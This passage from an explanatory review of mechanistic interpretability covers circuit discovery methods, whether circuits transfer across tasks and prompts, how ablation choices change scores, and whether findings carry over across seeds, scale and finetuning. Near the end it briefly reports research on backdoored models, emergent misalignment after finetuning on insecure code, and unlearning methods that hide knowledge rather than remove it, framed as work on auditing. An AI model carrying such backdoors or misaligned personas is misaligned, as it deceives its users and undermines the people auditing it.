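A vector has a fixed meaning in this sense if the same words rank highest whichever layer's matrix one uses. The lens gives only an average, while an output that researchers have moved passes through the model's actual layers on a particular prompt, so moving outputs is a useful check on the lens. Both approaches are most informative about vectors that influence what the model is ready to put into words. A vector that mainly affects where a later attention head attends could change its role without much change in the words it promotes.

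Shone and Dunlap's result is compatible with SAE features that look different at each layer, because an SAE describes everything in the stream at once. Suppose a neuron writes (1, 0), which promotes "John", and an SAE at that layer learns (1, 0) as a feature. A few layers later, another neuron writes (0, 1.5), which promotes "apostle", whenever the first direction is present. The two directions now always occur together as (1, 1.5), so an SAE trained there can describe them with a single feature. The cosine similarity between the two SAEs' features is 1/√3.25, or about 0.55, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7. A researcher would report that the "John" feature had disappeared, although its vector is still in the stream and still promotes "John".

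Differences between seeds and the growing length of the residual stream's vectors widen the gap further by changing which features an SAE learns and which ones are active, even where the layers read a given vector in the same way. The fixed basis also describes only outputs, so two neurons at different layers can write nearly the same vector in response to quite different text. A label for what a neuron writes is therefore more likely to hold at another layer than a label for an SAE feature, which researchers have to check again against that layer's dictionary.

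## Testing a circuit on other prompts and other tasks

Finding a circuit made of attention heads and MLP blocks does not require retraining SAEs or matching their features between layers, but the circuit still comes from a particular set of prompts. Researchers choose those prompts to represent a task, such as addition, and usually treat the resulting circuit as the model's way of doing that task. This can be wrong because the circuit may stop working when the task is worded differently, or may matter just as much to unrelated tasks.

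### How automated discovery builds a circuit

Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit by hand, through many rounds of patching. Most newer studies use an algorithm. Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect prompts for the task, each with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer.
2. On every prompt, score each edge of the model's graph by its effect on the logit difference.
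3. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the highest-ranked edges, as many as it takes to reach a target faithfulness on held-out prompts, generally 0.8 or more.

Patching each edge separately would take one run of the model per edge, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

score = (activation on corrupted prompt − activation on original prompt) × gradient of the logit difference

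If an activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference falls by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the score is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes between the two values. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses five points.

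The third step assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Suppose that edge A scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B does the opposite, and edge C scores 0.3 on all of them. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so a circuit of two edges would consist of A and B. It would look like one mechanism with two parts, although no prompt uses both. An edge that scores 1 on only 5% of prompts would average 0.05 and be left out. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half would average 0 and also be left out, even though it matters on every prompt.

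### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested the assumption by breaking it on purpose. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding prompts, which list what is in each of several boxes and then ask about one box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and scored the circuit on each task separately:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
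|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, so the model seems to do the two tasks differently. Yet running the algorithm on mixed prompts produced a single circuit that scores well on both. This circuit mostly combines parts of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Results were similar for the other models, task pairs and scoring methods tested.

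A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a task has a single mechanism. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture might spend a long time looking for a single algorithm in the circuit.

### Variants of one task

Prompts for a single task could also contain a mixture, though a less obvious one than addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For example, they used three names instead of two in the indirect-object task, or asked about the eighth box instead of the first. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain.

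| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Across the other three tasks, 15 pairs transfer in both directions, 16 in one direction and 4 in neither. Even a modest drop in score counts as a failure if it exceeds the noise.

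Some drops were large, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Testing only the first position would have given a high score to a circuit that poorly explains how the model finds items in lists.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. A circuit for adding three numbers may well contain everything needed for adding two, so that both variants share a mechanism and the harder one extends it. Partly overlapping mechanisms could also produce one-way transfer. The seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

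Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split in GPT-2 small. They took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written from several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways, a complete circuit for it may be out of reach, and nobody can reliably predict what changing a known circuit will do on an unseen template. They also tried models trained to have sparse connections, which might have forced all templates through one circuit, but found no strong evidence that this solved the problem.

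### Sorting the prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose sorting the prompts into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group with the usual methods. Their version sorts prompts by which edges matter:

1. Score every edge on each prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
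3. Compress these lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find one circuit for each group.

When the prompts came from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit works on the other. All the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

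Separating the prompts is only useful if the resulting circuits differ in what they explain. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random and found a circuit for each random group. Their own groups gave circuits that clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups gave such a separation in two pairs. For pairs whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method therefore works best where the difference is already large. For variants of a single task, the researchers also told the method how many groups to look for. They treat the groups as hypotheses and leave open how to decide which group a new prompt belongs to.

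### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control with a natural mix of tokens, and ran each three times on five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. To find the circuits they used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal has little effect.

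The circuits looked specialised because they differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges found only for one band also helped on the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the copying. They call the result "phantom specialization". A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

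A negative result like this could mean the tests were too weak. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

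This weakens any argument that relies on overlap alone, including the one based on the near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' templates. The two agreement results don't contradict each other, because frequency and phrasing are different kinds of change. But showing that two templates use different mechanisms requires running each circuit on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues did run that test, and their copying-type task, sequence completion, transferred in all nine pairs, which fits the Pythia result. Overlap was also a poor guide to transfer in their results. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

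A task is likely to have several valid circuits because models contain backup routes. An algorithm that keeps only one of two redundant edges may keep a different one each time it runs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, one task can have circuits with no parts in common. Sampling adds to the variation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it exactly instead of estimating it. Averaging over a finite sample leaves some of this noise, and a fixed cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits.

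Part of the noise comes from the estimate itself. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the two prompts, even at steps where the activation hardly changes. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 4 in the second, with gradients of 3 and 0.5. EAP-IG gives (4 / 2) × (3 + 0.5) = 7, while CEAP gives 3 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is closer to the activation's real effect. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same collection, CEAP's circuits overlapped across the samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

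### Consistency and specificity

Testing a circuit on variants of a task shows whether it covers enough of the task, but not whether it is specific to that task, since a component the model needs for everything would pass every such test. Li and Subramani measured both properties on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam called ARC. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

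For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then defined:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

specificity gap for task A = (accuracy lost on A when ablating A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A when ablating each other task's circuit)

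If each prompt's circuit has 20 units and on average 15 of them belong to S, reuse is 75%. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 40 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

They also compared each task's circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, because removing any large part of a model does some damage. They define necessity as how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the real circuit than from ablating the random set, as a share of its normal accuracy. The table gives results for two kinds of unit and two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find neuron circuits.

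| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Whole components recur across a task's prompts, but ablating another task's circuit of components harms performance on the task nearly as much as ablating its own. Few neurons recur across a task's prompts, although the task depends far more on its own neurons than on those of other tasks.

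The size of the units explains some of this. Each of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. Under EAP-IG, a circuit of the top 10% of components has about 24 members, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. But size doesn't explain everything, because in the Llama and Qwen models, two tasks' circuits shared less than half of their combined components and the specificity gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

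Neurons recurred much less than components at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30%. This is evidence against the possibility that neuron reuse was low only because the 10% cut-off puts more than 20,000 neurons into every prompt's circuit, many of which may be noise. The necessity scores show that the few neurons that did recur mattered. Low reuse is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that 200 neurons can account for a choice between two verb forms, because their prompts for each circuit followed a single sentence pattern, while two questions from a science exam may have little in common except their format.

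In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons, even though a feature is supposed to represent a whole concept and so might have combined the strengths of both units. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits.

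Results on the indirect-object task suggest that the units that recur across prompts can exclude those that determine the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. A low reuse score may therefore mean that the model is applying the same procedure to different names.

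The choice of scoring method can affect a circuit's contents more than the choice of task. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Li and Subramani tested whether components are specific to a task by ablating only those that appeared in every prompt's circuit for one task but not in another task's circuit. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the one clear exception. Ablating its components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some tasks may therefore have dedicated components, but researchers have to test for them one task at a time.

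### Shared components and shared algorithms

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) took a more hopeful view of overlap in an earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 Medium on the indirect-object task and on Colored Objects, where a prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour. When they took the most important 2% of attention heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same.

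The heads also seemed to play the same roles. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word (the name in the indirect-object task, the object in Colored Objects), and late "mover" heads copy the answer to the output. The main difference is in the heads between these stages, where inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task, while in Colored Objects other heads point them towards the object in the question. Merullo and colleagues concluded that a model's behaviour might come from a fairly small number of general building blocks.

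On the Colored Objects task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help. Merullo and colleagues forced three of them to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to make the heads attend to them. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. When the researchers changed only the three inhibition heads, accuracy rose to 81.5% and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is evidence that the connection between the two groups of heads works in both tasks, which the 78% overlap could not establish alone.

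Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. In their own data, the circuits for addition and for science questions overlap heavily, and it is hard to see what algorithm those tasks would share. The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, because their circuits contain only attention heads, while most of the shared components Li and Subramani found were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, often a sign that a head is idle. Merullo and colleagues also point to a task where the model is given the year in which something began and must complete the end year with a later one. The published circuit for that task in GPT-2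 small has essentially nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit. However, Merullo and colleagues did not measure how much ablating the shared heads damages unrelated tasks.

Lack of specificity may not be a defect. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that training may favour components that serve many purposes, and that a model could handle new situations precisely because it applies the same retrieval operations everywhere. If so, the shared components are worth studying in their own right. But if a component supports many tasks, a researcher who ablates or edits it to change one behaviour should expect to change others.

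### Circuit stability and the model's own generalisation

If a model that reuses its parts generalises better, circuits might help predict where it will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea without choosing a cut-off. Sun's "soft circuit" gives every edge a number, its average effect on performance, and keeps them all. To compare two subtasks, one ranks the edges by importance in each and computes the rank correlation:

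stability = average over pairs of subtasks of ρ(c₁, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two soft circuits. If there are several ways to divide the task into subtasks, the lowest average counts.

Sun divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths of the first and second numbers, from one to eight digits each. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, such as sums where both numbers have the same length and sums where the second number is longer. The number of families depends on the threshold: there is one family at 0.4, and most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79. But a separate plot that used no threshold showed similar clusters.

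Gemma's soft circuits for mirrored addition subtasks, such as 12 + 3456 and 3456 + 12, fell into different families, and its accuracy on such pairs sometimes differed by more than 20 points. A model that understood addition would treat both orders alike. Within a family, accuracy changed smoothly as the numbers grew longer. Sun also found that when two larger models reasoned step by step about whether statements about sports were plausible, their soft circuits became more stable and their accuracy rose.

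These are correlations, and interpreting them requires knowledge of the task. In Boolean expressions with only "not", brackets never change the answer, so a competent model should use the same circuit with and without them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, and Sun counts different circuits as a good sign. The sports experiment divided the prompts at random, so, as Sun notes, it measured variation between samples more than between real subtasks. Different soft circuits could also carry out the same algorithm, as the 75 Pythia circuits did.

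A model can also use the same components consistently and still perform a task poorly. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, through training and found that components recurred most within the first 32 billion tokens, long before the model performed above chance on most of the tasks.

### How the ablation affects the score

All these tests rely on ablation, so their scores depend on how researchers ablate. Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which had a published score of 87%, and varied only the test. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average over prompts, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

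A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

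Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme values come from the formula, which divides by the full model's effect. An error of 0.5 is 12.5% of an effect of 4, but 5,000% of an effect of 0.01. This explains the outliers well, but it less clearly explains the ordinary spread, since scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

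Bayat Makou and colleagues identify another source of inflated scores. In many studies, researchers select particular edges, but when they test the circuit they keep every outgoing edge of any component that sends a selected edge. The tested circuit is therefore larger than the published one. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

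Some of these choices have no correct answer, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Replacing its activity with that from another prompt changes nothing, since the positions are the same, so the edge seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the position information, which makes the edge essential. Both circuits are correct, because keeping track of position is part of the task only when the edge is set to zero.

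Comparisons between circuits may be more robust than the scores, provided that every circuit is tested with the same ablation. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments, replacing ablated activations with averages instead of zeros. The mean specificity gap under EAP-IG rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points for whole components and from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neurons, so it remained much larger for neurons.

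## Comparing findings between models

A circuit may hold up under new wording, new tasks and a different ablation but still exist in only one model. Most people who rely on interpretability findings want to apply them to another model, such as next year's version or a competitor's. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, criticises researchers for mostly treating universality as a single yes/no question. It splits this into several questions and finds that their answers differ.

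### What "the same circuit" could mean

A shared function, Trott's minimum requirement, is one of five axes along which he thinks a mechanism could generalise. His main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences:

| Axis | What two models would have in common | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | a component that meets the same definition | present in models of various sizes |
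| Position | the same layer, or the same relative depth | similar relative depths |
| Development | the component appears after a similar amount of training | similar trajectories |
| Relations | the component works with the same kinds of partner | always paired with a previous-token head |
| Configuration | the weights occupy a corresponding region of weight space | none cited |

Suppose a text mentions "Captain Ahab" and later reaches the word "Captain" again. An induction circuit predicts "Ahab" in three steps:

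1. At the first "Ahab", a previous-token head in an earlier layer records that the token before it was "Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", the induction head looks for a position with that record and finds "Ahab".
3. The induction head copies "Ahab" to the output, which raises its logit.

Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur across models. Their function concerns tokens, the units that models work with, rather than a category that people invented, and copying a repeated sequence directly helps a model predict text. Neither reason would apply to a circuit for sarcasm, so induction heads are a poor guide to how often circuits in general recur.

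The four kinds of evidence in the table are also not independent. An induction head can't work without the record from the earlier head, so any model with induction heads must also have the relation between the two, as Trott acknowledges. Position and development are more informative because the definition of an induction head doesn't specify them.

### The same design with a new seed

Two models that differ only in their seed should be the easiest case. Trott tested it on previous-token heads, using nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he gave each model ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the preceding token:

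R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, R is 0.8.

At all four model sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, jump and level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. The similar timing of the rise is better evidence, although it may come from the training data, which was the same for all the models.

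The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and agreement between model sizes was low. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Pythia-14M's ability to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word also developed similarly with every seed, but the layer containing the key heads varied. Trott's study measured only where heads attend, not whether the model uses their output.

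Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, examined every head instead of one kind. They trained 26 GPT-like designs with 7 to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each with twelve. They scored a head's stability as follows:

1. Run 100 prompts through the model and record the head's attention pattern, the table of how much each token attends to each other token.
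2. Compute the cosine similarity between this pattern and that of every head in the same layer of a model with another seed, and average it over the prompts.
3. Keep the score of the best match.
4. Repeat for all the other seeds and average the results.

Middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. In designs with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the model, and deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern.

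The cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns depends partly on prompt length, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of a head's behaviour is preserved. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first. They agree at the first token, which can attend only to itself, and at the second, whose previous token is the first, but nowhere else. Their cosine similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 2/n, which is 0.67 for three tokens but 0.04 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may arise because short prompts limit how much the attention patterns of different heads can differ.

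The best-match rule also tends to give higher scores to layers whose heads resemble one another, because each head then has several close matches. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers differed most from their neighbours, so those layers could score lower even if retraining changed every layer equally.

Bali and colleagues also trained each design with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW, which additionally shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the heads clearly more stable in eight- and twelve-layer models but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore build models that predict text about equally well but whose heads are reproducible to different degrees.

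The residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads did. Bali and colleagues compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs and compares that pattern of similarities with another model's. CKA and the head score are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little. Still, the result suggests that retrained models may hold similar information in the stream but distribute the computation differently among their heads. If so, a finding about what the stream represents is more likely to generalise to a retrained model than a finding about which head wrote that information.

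### The same circuit later in training and at other sizes

Developers often keep training a model after researchers have studied it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the components that support them appeared after similar numbers of tokens at every size.

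The circuit for the indirect-object task kept the same overall algorithm even when different heads took over its steps. The components in a circuit tended to stay the same once an ability had appeared, especially in larger models, but sometimes changed considerably late in training. Circuits in larger models had more components.

A description of a circuit's steps may remain correct after a list of its head numbers goes out of date. However, a description such as "detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, copy the other one" is easier to satisfy, because many arrangements of heads would fit it. Someone who wants to edit or monitor a particular head has to find it again in each new version of the model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* concludes that studies of small, fully trained models can inform work on larger ones. The evidence supports this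 for the algorithms of simple tasks, within the range of model sizes it covers.

### Using a base model's SAE after finetuning

Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Because it starts from the base model's weights, the finetuned model may keep much the same internal directions. If it does, researchers can apply the base model's SAE to it without retraining the SAE.

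*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested whether SAEs trained on a base model still work on a finetuned version of it. The finetuned models were a first-generation Gemma 2B trained further on Python code and a Mistral 7B trained further on mathematics. The average cosine similarity between the base and finetuned models' activations was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. The SAE performed much worse on nearly every measure when applied to the finetuned Gemma, but its performance stayed within a reasonable range on the finetuned Mistral.

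Two cases are too few to tell what caused the different results, because the models differed in size and subject matter, and the Gemma model had an extra round of finetuning to follow instructions. Some of Gemma's individual features still behaved similarly, even though the SAE as a whole reconstructed the activations badly. The post also cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that an SAE that fails to transfer can recover after further training that takes fairly little compute.

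Results for pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, are similarly mixed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's public SAEs to pruned Gemma models and found that the share of variance the SAEs failed to reconstruct depended on the pruning method as well as the amount pruned. For Gemma 3 1B, this share was 1.1% before pruning. Removing half the weights by a method called Wanda raised it to 2.4%, while removing the smallest half raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

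Researchers also use a fixed SAE to measure how finetuning changed a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) correctly argues that because the SAE stays the same, any change in its features reflects a real shift in the model, but the change does not show what kind of shift occurred. If finetuning creates a concept that the old dictionary lacks, the SAE can only leave it in the reconstruction error or spread it over existing features, whose labels would mislead. It is therefore worth checking the reconstruction error on the finetuned model before interpreting any change in features.

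Even with that caution, the method has produced useful findings. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that the change was concentrated in a small subset of features at layer 25. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used SAEs to study why GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after finetuning on insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which describes the same research, reports that a "misaligned persona" feature controls this behaviour. The SAE was trained on GPT-4o's base model, so at least one of its features remained informative after finetuning drastically changed the model's behaviour.

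### Neurons after finetuning

Neurons are simpler to compare between a base model and its finetuned version, because each neuron has an obvious counterpart at the same place in the other model. Researchers still have to check that the neuron's function is unchanged, since finetuning can alter what activates it and what it writes to the residual stream.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in this way in models that researchers had deliberately given unusual behaviours. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, as GPT-4o did, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They conclude that finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. They used the neurons that changed to find the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights.

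If finetuning mostly repurposes existing neurons, their labels from the base model remain a reasonable starting point for an audit. Shone and Dunlap found similar evidence in their study of unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

But narrowly finetuned models may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that finetuning on one narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, across models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The base and finetuned models' activations differ even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding this difference to the finetuned model's activations makes it write text that resembles its finetuning data. An ordinary commercial model is trained much more broadly, which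 may leave less obvious traces and change more neurons. Reuse in narrowly finetuned models is therefore weak evidence about reuse in commercial models.

### Similar spaces without matching features

Separately trained models have different activation spaces, so researchers cannot match their features by direction.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the features of two models have a similar arrangement, even if the SAEs have learned different features. They compared eight pairs of models, including Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, in four steps:

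1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common, and cases where several features share a partner.
3. Compare the arrangement of the remaining features' decoder directions.
4. Repeat with random pairings to see what score chance would produce.

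The third step used two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two models' lists. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's set of directions to its main dimensions, then finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best between the models.

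Rotating a model's whole space changes neither measure. Suppose model A represents "joy" as (1, 0) and "grief" as (0, 1), while model B represents "joy" as (0, 1) and "grief" as (−1, 0). The two "joy" directions have a cosine similarity of 0, and A's "grief" coincides with B's "joy". But the distance between "joy" and "grief" is √2 in both models, and a quarter turn maps A's vectors onto B's. Ignoring rotation is appropriate because the choice of axes is arbitrary.

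An RSA score can also be high when the features are paired wrongly. Suppose each model has six features on a line, with two emotions at 0 and 1, two numbers at 10 and 11, and two cities at 30 and 31. Suppose also that every feature is paired with the wrong member of its group, so that the first emotion in one model goes with the second in the other. Nine of the 15 distances stay the same, and the other six change by only 2. The rank correlation is still 0.90, even though every pair is wrong, because the score mostly reflects the distances between groups.

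Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several models. Their main baseline, random pairing, would not detect the error in the example because it also scrambles the topics. But for specific topics they also shuffled pairs within a topic, which would detect it. The filtering in the second step raised the scores considerably, so the results apply only to features that already had a plausible partner, not to the whole dictionary. The results support the claim that models arrange concepts in similar ways, which could help researchers transfer a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activity to change its behaviour) between models, but they do not guarantee that a particular feature has a counterpart.

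Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar function. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) modified a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to make its representations of the same problem more alike across human languages. In a Gemma model, CKA, a measure of geometric similarity, rose by between 0.25 and 0.41, but the modified SAE didn't do better at any of 16 layers on a test of whether the representations were interchangeable. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it did better at every layer tested. These comparisons were between languages within one model, but representations in different models could also have similar geometry without being interchangeable.

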